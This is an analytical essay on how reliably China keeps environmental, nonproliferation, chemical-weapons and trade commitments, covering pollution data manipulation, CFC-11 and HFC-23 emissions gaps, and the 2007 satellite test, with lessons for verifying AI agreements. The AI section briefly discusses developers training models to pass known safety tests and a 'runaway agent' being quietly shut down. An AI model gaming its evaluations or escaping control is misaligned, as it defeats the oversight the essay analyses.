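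A later change in how cities reported their data gave a better idea of how much they had underreported pollution. Until 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to higher levels of government, and nobody validated them. The central government then ordered cities, in three waves ending in 2014, to connect their stations to a system that sent it readings in real time and raised an alert if neighbouring stations disagreed. Because the instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, a jump in reported pollution on the day a city joined would most likely mean that the city had been underreporting.

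Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported PM10 rose immediately when monitoring was automated at 654 stations in 123 cities. The increase was 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. Readings from satellites and American consulates did not change at that point. Among the 74 cities for which the team could estimate the increase separately, it was statistically significant in 33 and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12.

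The jump was even bigger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for their deadline to join. Cities that joined earlier might have picked a season when the air was improving anyway, to hide the jump. A more serious gap in the evidence is that 49 cities had stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before they joined, which makes their individual results less reliable.

Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more, while a city's record of corruption convictions predicted little. This suggests that the incentives of the job mattered more than whether a city had corrupt officials. Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, but their statistic measures how confident one can be that a city lowered its numbers near the cut-off, and is a poor measure of how much it lowered them.

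### Power plants and the stricter limit

From the end of 2013, China also required 14,410 firms to report their own pollution by uploading hourly readings from automatic monitors to public websites run by the provinces. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions".

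*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses emissions reports from 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai. It compares these reports with satellite readings for only 35 fairly isolated plants, because a satellite can't separate a plant's emissions from its neighbours'. Where the limit was looser, the plants reported a fall of about 28%, and the satellite readings fell by about 19%. In the key regions, where the limit was tighter, the plants reported a fall of about 40%, but the satellite readings stayed flat.

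Falsified data would explain this, and plant managers had a motive to falsify it because the penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Karplus and colleagues couldn't rule out another explanation, that plants had shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitors. The result for the key regions also comes from only 190 monthly observations, compared with 711 elsewhere.

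Many plants openly failed to meet the new limit. By June 2016 nearly half of the plants in the key regions still had not met it, and the worst performers tended to have small, old boilers. Chayes and Chayes blamed broken treaties on a lack of capacity, and the pattern here is similar. It also suggests that when a limit is stricter than companies can manage, some will violate it openly and some will lie, and the companies' own data can't show how common each is.

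### When the inspectors leave

Beijing usually responds to such problems with campaign-style enforcement, a short and intense drive from the top that overrides routine administration. Between December 2015 and late 2017, central inspection teams visited all 31 provincial-level regions. Each team stayed for about a month, made surprise visits to firms and opened complaint hotlines. The inspectors punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials to account.

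*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) uses public air monitors near 973 coal power plants in 89 cities to compare plants in cities under inspection with plants in cities not yet inspected. Beijing chose the order of visits for reasons unrelated to pollution, so the comparison is fairly convincing, though the monitors also pick up pollution from other sources. Sulphur dioxide fell by about a quarter during the visit and returned to its old level within two to three months. The final published estimates are a fall of 25 to 52%, with 54 to 62% of that reduction lost once the scrutiny ended.

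Many of the plants already owned scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust but are expensive to run. They most likely ran them properly only during the month when inspectors were present. Pollution came back soonest at plants owned by the central government, which outrank the city bureaus that are supposed to police them. The state telecoms operators also outrank local inspectors.

Beijing's own monitors would have shown pollution rising again. Karplus and Wu ask why Beijing allowed this, and suggest that the campaign did more to display central effort than to improve the air permanently. This could reasonably be taken as evidence that central will matters more than divided authority. It could also support the fragmented authoritarianism model, since the gap between orders and practice closed only while Beijing overrode the usual chain of command.

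Shen and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that before the inspections, the firms that contributed most to a city's industrial output broke emission standards more often than other firms, presumably because the local bureau didn't dare punish them. After the inspections this difference disappeared. They attribute the change to Beijing having begun to run campaigns in repeated waves, which made even powerful firms expect the inspectors to come back. Their data end in 2018, however, when the threat of another visit was still fresh.

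Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the improvement in air quality outlasted the first round of inspections, mainly for PM10 and sulphur dioxide. But *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports only a limited effect, confined to carbon monoxide and two sizes of particles, with no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. The two studies use different methods and cover different places, so the disagreement isn't surprising. Inspections usually change behaviour while they last, but their later effect seems to depend on the pollutant, the firm, and whether people expect another inspection.

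### What has narrowed the gap

Automatic monitoring is the clearest success, because local officials could no longer edit the numbers before Beijing saw them. But the power plants' monitors were automatic too, and their figures still diverged from the satellite's. This may be partly because the plants ran their own monitors, whereas Beijing could check a city's station against others nearby.

Cities soon found other ways to improve their reported air quality. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reported that police had arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors. Most responses were legal. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to show that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to places farther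 away. Officials hardly concealed these efforts. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary of the same research, mentions 121 government documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near the monitors.

In 2016 Beijing took the national monitoring stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run nearly 1,500 of them. It paid the companies itself and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that none would get too close to local officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how cities got round this by hiring the companies that ran their stations to do other work, such as monitoring an industrial zone.

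Among pairs of cities and companies that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018, the chance that a city gave its assigned company such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After the first contract, the pollution reported by that city's stations fell by 3 to 5%, while satellite readings did not change. Cities also punished fewer air polluters close to the stations. Cities chose when to sign, so the timing wasn't random. If they were rewarding companies that had already been lenient, one would expect reported pollution to drop before the contracts, but Fisman and colleagues found no such drop.

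The rise in contracts came from cities whose Party secretaries were young enough to be promoted at the next political turnover. Cities whose secretary was 58 or older, and so had little chance of promotion, showed no such effect. Career targets therefore give officials a reason to clean up and a reason to cheat, and their choice depends on how easily someone else can check the results. The targets did some good, since satellite data show that China's air generally improved between 2011 and 2016, even though many cities misreported their air quality for part of that time.

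From 2016, pilot provinces moved city environmental bureaus towards vertical control by taking over their budgets and appointments. Xu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*, used monthly data from 2014 to 2020 and found that data manipulation also fell where this happened. The effect was weaker where governments had growth targets to meet and stronger where the public cared more about the environment.

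Public pressure may have started the process. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles, which were usually worse than the official figures, and people began to doubt the government. Greenstone and colleagues count this among the causes of the new monitoring system. A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence that publicity works. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* reports that firms broke the rules less often and the air got cleaner in cities that the experiment had pushed to disclose more.

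### How much of this applies to AI

The most encouraging difference is that China has perhaps a dozen developers of frontier AI models to monitor, compared with more than 14,000 large polluters. Central inspectors could visit a coal plant only briefly, but Beijing could afford to keep a permanent team inside every one of these AI companies, so the tendency for compliance to lapse after inspectors leave would matter less.

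But the small number of developers also makes each one important. The firms that broke emission standards most often before the inspections were the ones their cities depended on, and Hangzhou has obvious reasons to protect Alibaba and DeepSeek. A city that has put start-up capital into a developer loses money as well as growth if a regulator delays the developer's next model, so it has a stronger motive to ignore violations than most cities had with a coal plant.

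The comparison with air pollution is weakest on measurement. The danger of an AI model has no agreed unit, whereas PM10 is measured in micrograms and a satellite can estimate pollution without the city's permission. Two laboratories may test the same model and disagree, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreign researchers can run their own tests, much as the American embassy ran its own air monitor, but they can't do this with a model that a company keeps to itself.

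A limit on training or compute is the agreement on the ladder that most resembles pollution control. It would set a number, apply to many sites, and rely on local governments to enforce it even though they gain from letting companies exceed it. Chips and electricity use can be measured, at least in principle. The blue-sky data suggest that inspectors should look closely at training runs reported just under the limit. Some of these reports would be accurate, since a company may simply train a smaller model, but others might describe parts of a larger run that the company had split up on paper.

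Required testing before release more closely resembles the air monitoring run by hired companies. If a laboratory tests a developer's models and also sells services to that developer, or to the city that has invested in it, Fisman and colleagues' results give good reason to expect lenient marks. Beijing could choose the laboratory itself and ban it from doing other business with the developer or the city, but it might struggle to find enough qualified laboratories willing to accept those terms. Developers would also probably fix the dangers on the test and give less attention to the others, much as the clean-up focused on the area around the monitors.

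Talks, shared testing practice and a declaration of restraint on military AI require nothing of companies or cities, so the pollution studies provide little evidence about whether China would keep such commitments.

Incident notification resembles pollution reporting before automation, when local bureaus reported whatever figures they liked. Incidents can be harder to detect than pollution, because no satellite would pick up a runaway agent that a Hangzhou company had quietly shut down. If Beijing lowered a province's evaluation score for every incident, it would probably receive fewer reports even if the number of incidents did not fall. A rule that punished only late reporting and concealment would give Zhejiang's internet regulator less reason to give an incident the lower grade, though Beijing would still have to discover some unreported incidents.

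## China's record under earlier international agreements

China's air-quality targets were domestic orders, so foreign governments had no right to complain when cities missed them. A treaty gives the other parties that right. China's promises about AI are too recent to judge, but its promises about chemicals, nuclear exports and trade go back decades.

### CFC-11

China joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1991. The treaty required it to phase out CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, by 2010. China received more money than any other country from the treaty's fund for helping developing countries convert their factories.

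*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024) describes which domestic bodies had to act. The environment ministry sets production quotas and issues licences, and it has led a coordinating group with members from seventeen ministries and agencies. Local environmental and industrial offices do the inspections. They could monitor the roughly 50 legal producers of ozone-depleting chemicals fairly easily, but the foam industry consists of a great many small and medium-sized firms, and supervising them as strictly would have cost too much.

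From about 2013, some foam makers went back to CFC-11 as the usual substitute became more expensive. China was phasing out the substitute while new building standards increased demand for it. Small underground workshops made the CFC-11, and suppliers sold it already blended into a foam ingredient, so inspectors had to test the blend to find it.

In May 2018 American and European scientists were the first to report that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, probably from a source in East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought and tested samples in China. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a rise of 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern China, mainly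 around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

Chinese officials had known of some illegal trade. According to China Daily, they found 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes, a tiny amount compared with what scientists were measuring. Some local officials were also protecting the firms. One company representative, quoted by Cooling Post, said local officers phoned to tell him to shut his factory whenever the municipal environmental bureau was about to inspect it. People at other firms boasted to EIA of similar calls, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*.

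Beijing's first response was hostile. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegation called EIA's accusations baseless and suggested that scientists inform governments privately before publishing. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* summarises a letter in which the Chinese embassy in London said investigators had found no CFCs at 12 of 19 named firms, had detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six. By November, though, the delegation was calling China's own monitoring of these chemicals "extremely weak".

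The crackdown had already begun by late 2018, when officials inspected 1,172 companies, according to China's own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). They inspected another 656 in mid-2019. Officials destroyed three illegal production sites, one in Liaoning and two in Henan. They also targeted the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 plants in the country produced as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry kept supervisors at all 16 plants in two-week shifts. Companies set up a hotline and paid informants up to 500,000 yuan.

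Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes (±1,000) in 2019, 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–17 and slightly below the level before the cheating began. Science News reported that the region accounted for about 60% of the global decline.

It is less clear how much of this the crackdown achieved. Atmospheric levels of two related chemicals suggest that illegal production was already falling in 2017 and early 2018, perhaps because central inspection teams were touring the provinces. Inspectors reported finding about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three sites, less than 1% of the extra amount eastern China had been emitting each year. Most of the producers must have closed before inspectors arrived or never been caught.

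The CFC-11 case suggests that Beijing can make local officials and small firms comply when it wants to. But it only started trying seriously after foreigners had published evidence of the emissions.

### HFC-23

China's record on HFC-23 has been worse. The gas doesn't harm the ozone layer, but one tonne warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories produce it as a by-product of HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and to make Teflon. In 2021, China accepted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires it to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable".

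Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that only about two dozen Chinese factories are responsible for most of the HFC-23. Many already have incinerators because a UN carbon-trading scheme paid them to destroy the gas from 2006. Running an incinerator costs $5 to $9 per kilogram of HFC-23 destroyed, or less than a dollar per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided.

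China reported that it had destroyed 45% of its HFC-23 in 2015, 98% in 2017 and 99.8% in 2018. Stanley, Say and colleagues calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that Chinese and Indian measures should have cut global emissions of the gas by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Air samples showed that global emissions had instead reached a record 15,900 (±900) tonnes in 2018.

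That global figure could not show which country was responsible. Park et al. (2023), in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, used measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island downwind of China. Between 2015 and 2019, eastern China emitted about 23,700 (± 3,600) tonnes more HFC-23 than the reports implied. The excess more likely came from known factories than from hidden ones.

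*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) extended the emissions record to 2023. The treaty's science panel adopted the new estimates in its *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). The report estimates that HFC-23 emissions from eastern China peaked at about 8,000 tonnes in 2019, fell to 4,600 in 2021, and were 5,600 (±700) in 2023. China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country that year.

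China also reported that its factories generated about 19,300 tonnes of the gas that year. If all the emissions measured from eastern China came from this waste gas, at least 29% of it escaped, whereas the official figures imply less than 5%. Some of the emissions probably come from other processes, such as turning HCFC-22 into Teflon, but Adam and colleagues estimate that these explain only a small part of the gap. The science panel considers the cause unresolved.

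For about twenty years before 2015, reported and measured global emissions of HFC-23 agreed well. During the last part of that period, foreign buyers paid Chinese factories for each tonne they destroyed, and the carbon-trading scheme verified the destruction. Reported and measured emissions diverged as that scheme ended and China's own programme took over. Payment and verification stopped at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. According to Yang, the payments also encouraged factories to produce extra HFC-23 so that they could be paid to burn it.

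Beijing has acknowledged the issue without accepting the numbers. From 15 September 2021, the environment ministry banned factories from releasing the gas directly, according to slides from FECO, its centre for foreign cooperation. A director at the centre told Undark (2023) that the ministry was looking into the issue. In January 2024 the ministry drafted rules requiring 99.99% destruction, but these were still not in force in May 2025. Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who contributed to the draft, told Inside Climate News that companies were complaining. At a treaty meeting in late 2024, the United States and Canada urged countries with large gaps to reduce them, and China's delegate called for more research and technical capacity.

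The treaty gives Beijing little reason to hurry. Neither its text nor its members' later decisions define "practicable", though projects supported by its fund for developing countries must limit HFC-23 releases to 0.1% of the weight of the main chemical produced, according to Adam and colleagues. But the head of the UN's ozone secretariat told Inside Climate News that the secretariat takes reported destruction at face value. In September 2026 China announced that it had exceeded its Kigali targets, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). A vice-minister said that China had destroyed an average of 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over five years, as reported by 张 (2026) in *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre*. If that average held in 2023, at most 2,300 tonnes of HFC-23 was left over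 that year, less than half of what scientists measured from eastern China alone.

Two dozen factories should be far easier to control than thousands of foam makers, so the number of actors can't explain why China did better on CFC-11. One difference is that making CFC-11 was plainly illegal, while the HFC-23 duty was vague. Another is that the CFC-11 producers were small underground workshops, which few officials above county level had reason to defend, whereas HCFC-22 producers are large, legal companies. Juhua, one of the biggest, belongs to Zhejiang province. If the ministry has spent years failing to get its rule past companies like these, that looks like fragmented authoritarianism, but it could equally mean that the leadership doesn't care enough to overrule them.

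### Ring magnets for Pakistan

In March 1992 China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and not to sell them specialised nuclear equipment unless international inspectors could check how the buyers used it.

Very few Chinese bodies had to comply. The China National Nuclear Corporation, a former ministry, ran the nuclear industry and sold abroad through a subsidiary, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation. The parent company also acted as the government's atomic energy authority, so it was supposed to regulate its own sales.

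In 1995 the subsidiary sold about 5,000 ring magnets, worth around $70,000 in total, to the laboratory in Kahuta that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The magnets go into the bearings of gas centrifuges, and international inspectors had no access to the site. American intelligence agencies found out about the sale, and the Washington Times reported it in February 1996.

The Clinton administration then had to decide whether China's leaders had known about the sale. Under a 1994 American law, a country that had "wilfully" helped another build a nuclear bomb could lose access to US export finance. Chinese officials denied that the leadership had approved the sale. In May 1996 the State Department said it would not impose sanctions, because it lacked evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully assisted Pakistan's weapons programme.

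This conclusion suited both governments, since American exporters stood to lose a lot of business. A minister could well have been unaware of a $70,000 order. But China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme for years, and company officials may have assumed that their leaders would want the help to continue. No public evidence settles whether the sale was an involuntary defection. Even with modern intelligence capabilities, the United States could not establish who in Beijing had known about one company's sale.

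China publicly pledged on 11 May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. That October the Washington Times reported that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment, and that the CIA thought senior officials had probably approved the deal. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken the May pledge.

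Beijing built a system to control nuclear exports. In 1997 it issued regulations on these exports, limited them to designated companies, and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of states that agree on which nuclear exports need safeguards. Rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, followed in 1998. The government also separated the atomic energy authority from the nuclear corporation. Exporters now needed a licence, and the trade and foreign ministries could become involved before customs let a sensitive shipment leave. In 2004 China joined the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group.

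Evan Medeiros, in *Chasing the Dragon* (2005), a RAND study of these controls, found that China had made real progress in writing the rules but was still weak at enforcing them. The later case of Li Fangwei, a trader based in Dalian who supplied Iran's missile programme for years, fits that assessment. American prosecutors charged him in 2009, but he kept trading from China, and they charged him again in 2014. The comparison with nuclear exports is imperfect because missile parts fell under different rules. Still, Beijing could restrict nuclear exports to a few state companies, while a private trader could set up new front companies whenever Washington blacklisted the old ones.

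Central control did not prevent every dispute. China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines bar such sales to countries that keep some facilities closed to inspectors. Beijing said an earlier agreement covered the reactors, which other members doubted. The leadership had chosen to support a close ally over following a strict reading of the guidelines, and nobody suggested that a company had acted without permission.

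### Foreign inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of foreign inspectors working through China's layers of government to inspect Chinese companies. The treaty took effect in April 1997, with China among its original members. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, because some ingredients of nerve agents are also used to make pesticides, plastics and ink.

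Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to designate a national authority. China's has moved between ministries as the government reorganised, and its office is now in MIIT, which also has a leading role in AI. Provincial-level offices pass on its instructions, collect companies' figures on the chemicals they made, used and traded, and help to check them. MIIT's office combines the figures into declarations for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

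The OPCW then chooses plants to inspect. It gives a government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a plant that handles the more sensitive "Schedule 2" chemicals, and at least 120 hours for most other civilian sites. The national authority tells the province, which tells the plant, and Chinese officials escort the inspectors. At the less sensitive sites, the inspectors have up to 24 hours to tour the plant and look at records. They mainly check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't making the most dangerous chemicals. Companies can protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment or restricting access to some papers, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

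The OPCW announces its visits, so a plant can tidy up first. A warning from a local official, which ruined surprise checks on foam makers, would therefore make little difference. The treaty's designers accepted advance notice because chemical plants are hard to disguise. A company can hide a barrel in two days, but a reactor, its pipework and the chemical traces inside them are much harder to remove.

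The inspections cover only a small sample. Each year, the OPCW can inspect a country's less sensitive plants up to three times plus 5% of the number of declared sites, with a maximum of 20 inspections. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and China has far more. If a country had 1,000 sites, each equally likely to be chosen, a site would be inspected about once every 50 years on average. The system therefore depends heavily on the national authority and its provincial offices to make companies report honestly.

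China says it has submitted its declarations on time, and the OPCW has carried out several hundred inspections there. No public record suggests that a province has refused to let inspectors in. One reason may be that the Chemical Weapons Convention serves Chinese interests. It obliges Japan to find and destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China in 1945. Membership also spares Chinese chemical exporters the trade restrictions that non-members face. The inspections require little of a pesticide company beyond paperwork and an occasional visit.

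China's good record under the Chemical Weapons Convention has gaps, though. The OPCW doesn't publish its inspection reports, so outsiders can't tell how often Chinese declarations contain mistakes. In May 1997, weeks after the treaty took effect, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, a Hong Kong company and five Chinese citizens for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme, though it said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. More recently, the State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance because of research into toxins and drugs that could be used as weapons. Routine inspections of declared plants would reveal little about research in an undeclared military laboratory.

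Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. No member did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years. A government that accused China and found nothing would be embarrassed, as the United States had been in 1993 after insisting that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none. Chinese officials had reason to remember the incident when Americans later asked for access to other things.

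### Trade rulings

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and promised to open many markets and apply WTO rules throughout the country, including to local government measures. If another member thinks China has broken a rule, it can bring a case before a panel. If China loses, it has a reasonable period, often about a year, to change the measure. If it doesn't, the other member can ask for permission to retaliate.

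The Ministry of Commerce handles WTO cases, but other agencies are usually responsible for the measures being challenged. These were the culture and propaganda agencies, among others, in the dispute over imported books and films, and the central bank in the dispute over bank cards. The ministry cannot rewrite their rules, so it has to persuade them or appeal to the State Council. A WTO ruling probably helps because it gives the ministry a deadline and a credible threat of lost exports.

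Detecting a breach is comparatively easy, because China has to publish its trade rules and foreign companies notice when they can't sell. But they dispute whether China has really corrected the breach.

China has sometimes clearly complied with World Trade Organization rulings against it. After losing a case about extra charges on imported car parts, it dropped the charges in 2009. After losing another about rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, it abolished its export quotas and duties on them in 2015.

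The dispute over bank cards followed a different pattern. In 2012 a panel found that China had unfairly favoured its own network, UnionPay, in part of the card market, but rejected the American claim that UnionPay had a complete monopoly. China withdrew the offending rules in 2013. But foreign networks needed a licence, and the central bank did not publish detailed application rules until 2016. American Express received a licence through a joint venture in 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture received one in 2023, by which time Chinese consumers had largely moved to paying by phone.

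Timothy Webster's *Paper Compliance* (2014) gave this problem its name. Beijing normally amends or repeals a measure after a ruling against it, usually on time, but the trade that the ruling was supposed to free may not follow. The film case is another standard example. China lost it in 2009 and settled with the United States in 2012 by raising its annual quota of revenue-sharing foreign films from 20 to 34, but the state kept control of film imports.

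In *China's Implementation of the Rulings of the World Trade Organization* (2019), Weihuan Zhou takes a more favourable view, judging China's record generally good and arguing that China has used the flexibility that the rulings left it. A panel normally tells a government to bring a measure into line with the rules, but does not specify how much more foreigners must be able to sell. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu likewise concluded in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018) that China had complied reasonably well in response to complaints. Other WTO members also do the minimum. After the United States lost a case about its cotton subsidies, it paid Brazil for years so that it could keep most of the subsidies.

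The two assessments disagree less about the facts than about what counts as compliance. Zhou asks whether China did what the ruling required, and Webster also asks whether foreign companies got what they had hoped for. Webster's question is more useful for an AI agreement, because China could satisfy the text by publishing a rule that requires tests before release, and then let regulators accept tests that no model fails.

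Local governments are the weakest part of China's trade record. WTO members are supposed to report all their subsidies. According to the US Trade Representative, China reported no local subsidies until July 2016, and then listed mainly those the United States had already challenged. Beijing may not have known what every city was paying, and it may also have preferred not to give its rivals a list. In 2014 the State Council ordered ministries and local governments to check new measures against WTO rules, which suggests it thought some measures were causing trouble abroad without Beijing's knowledge.

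### Comparing the records

| Case | Actors to control | Central interest in complying | Outside detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | About 50 legal producers, thousands of small foam makers and some hidden workshops | Low until the scandal, then high | Strong: air samples and undercover buyers | Years of cheating, then a rapid fall in emissions |
| HFC-23 | About two dozen large factories | Apparently modest | Good for eastern China, poor elsewhere | Emissions below their peak but far above reports |
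| Nuclear exports | A few state companies at first, later private traders too | Rose as relations with Washington came to depend on it | Intelligence agencies, with little view of who gave orders | A real control system, with uneven enforcement |
| Chemical weapons | More than a thousand civilian plants, all provinces and the military | High for civilian industry, unknown for military research | Regular inspections of declared sites only | Routine cooperation; unresolved American suspicions |
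| WTO rulings | One or two ministries in most cases, local governments for subsidies | Varies with the industry | Easy for published rules, hard for informal barriers | Usually formal compliance, sometimes little change in the market |

Beijing's interests predict China's record under these agreements better than the number of actors involved. If divided authority were the main obstacle, results should get worse as that number rises. But the chemical weapons treaty involves every province and has worked fairly smoothly, while two dozen HFC-23 factories have produced one of the largest known gaps between a Chinese report and an outside measurement. Beijing acted forcefully on CFC-11 once its reputation was at stake, and on nuclear exports once it wanted American nuclear technology and better relations with the United States.

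But after a failure, it is easy to infer that the central leaders didn't care. The HFC-23 case is weaker evidence against the fragmentation theory because the ministry did try to write a strict rule. Divided authority also affected how long problems lasted. Local protection helped the foam makers keep cheating for about five years, and the nuclear corporation could sell the magnets without asking an independent regulator.

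Outside evidence seems to have mattered in nearly every case. Within four months, Chinese delegates went from calling EIA's report baseless to admitting weak monitoring, while scientists were publishing more measurements. Where the evidence is incomplete or the obligation is vague, as with HFC-23, officials have had much more room to argue. The first denial does not prove that Beijing had ordered or approved the cheating, since the delegation may have believed what provincial offices had told the ministry.

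These cases are not a representative sample of China's international commitments. Scholars and journalists can't write about violations that nobody discovered, and they overlook many routine agreements that China keeps. Foreign governments tend to bring the WTO cases they expect to win. China also chose which treaties to join, and as Downs and colleagues argued, states can have an excellent compliance record because they sign agreements that require little of them. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention after deciding that it didn't need chemical weapons, but it has made no such decision about powerful AI.

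The cases also span thirty years. The ring magnet sale happened when state companies had much more freedom and China had almost no export control law, so it is weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do today. CFC-11 and HFC-23 are better evidence about Xi's China, because most of the cheating and all of the response came after he took power. Both show that a more centralised government can still miss large violations or fail to stop them.

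A bigger difficulty is that most of these treaties control physical things. A measuring station in South Korea can detect CFC-11 drifting from China without China's cooperation. Ring magnets have to cross a border, and a chemical plant stays in place while inspectors travel from The Hague. A company can copy an AI model's weights to another data centre in hours without a customs form, and the copying leaves no trace in the original. Chips and data centres are physical, so limits on compute resemble the older treaties more than limits on model capabilities do.

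Chemical treaties also rely on lists that change slowly. A listed chemical such as CFC-11 stays the same, and a laboratory anywhere can identify it. If negotiators defined a dangerous AI model by the compute used to train it, developers might be able to reach the same abilities with much less compute within a year. The WTO cases are closer to this problem because they concern rules rather than goods. In those cases, China and its trading partners have often agreed that a rule had changed, then argued for years about whether the change made any practical difference.

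An AI agreement may also have to work faster. CFC-11 emissions were abnormally high for at least four years, but scientists think this didn't substantially delay the ozone layer's recovery, so there was time for air samples, a denial, an investigation and a crackdown. By contrast, someone using an AI model to attack a power grid could do the damage before a foreign government could ask Beijing for an explanation.

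## Cases in which the military and the diplomats acted apart

A foreign government that wants an explanation from Beijing will usually ask the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA). If the matter concerns the Chinese armed forces, the MFA may know less about it than the foreign government does.

### One chain of command

The Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), ranks above every ministry and about level with the State Council, according to *China's Assertive Behavior*, Swaine's 2011 study of the army's part in foreign policy. The commission's chairman is the Party leader, and the other members are generals, except for the leader's chosen successor when there is one. China has no civilian equivalent of the American defence secretary, and two generals who serve as the commission's vice-chairmen do most of that job.

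The CAC, MIIT and the other civilian bodies can't make promises on the military's behalf or inspect its laboratories. The MFA is in a particularly weak position. It represents China in AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the PLA, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026).

The Chinese officials, scholars and officers Swaine asked knew of no formal rule that made the PLA consult diplomats before it tested a weapon or sent ships near another country. The Party leader approved major weapons programmes but almost certainly did not hear about individual tests beforehand. Even inside the PLA, the departments that ran tests and exercises outranked the office that dealt with foreigners and did not routinely consult it.

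Xi Jinping has changed the system that existed under Hu Jintao. He reorganised the high command and created a National Security Commission, where Party, government and military leaders sit together. Two of the three incidents that people usually cite as evidence of poor coordination happened before those changes, and one after.

### The satellite, January 2007

On 11 January 2007 a PLA missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite about 530 miles up. China had given no warning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* (2007). The White House made the test public on 18 January. Mulvenon's *Rogue Warriors?* traces what Chinese officials said next. On 19 January a foreign ministry spokesman said he had seen only the foreign reports, and the defence ministry's foreign affairs office said it was not aware of any test. Chinese diplomats privately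 confirmed the test to a visiting American official a day or two later. The foreign ministry confirmed it publicly on 23 January, 12 days after the test.

Beyond that, what Hu and the MFA knew about the test is a matter of inference. Mulvenon considered three possibilities: that Hu did not know about the test or perhaps even the programme, that he knew about the programme but not the date, or that he knew about the test and misjudged how foreigners would react. Mulvenon found the second possibility the most plausible. *China's ASAT Test* (Saunders and Lutes, 2007) summarised a discussion among American specialists, who thought Hu had almost certainly approved the programme, and some of whom thought he might have approved each test. The specialists concluded from the MFA's muddled response that nobody had told it in advance. By contrast, when China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, it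 had a statement ready the same day.

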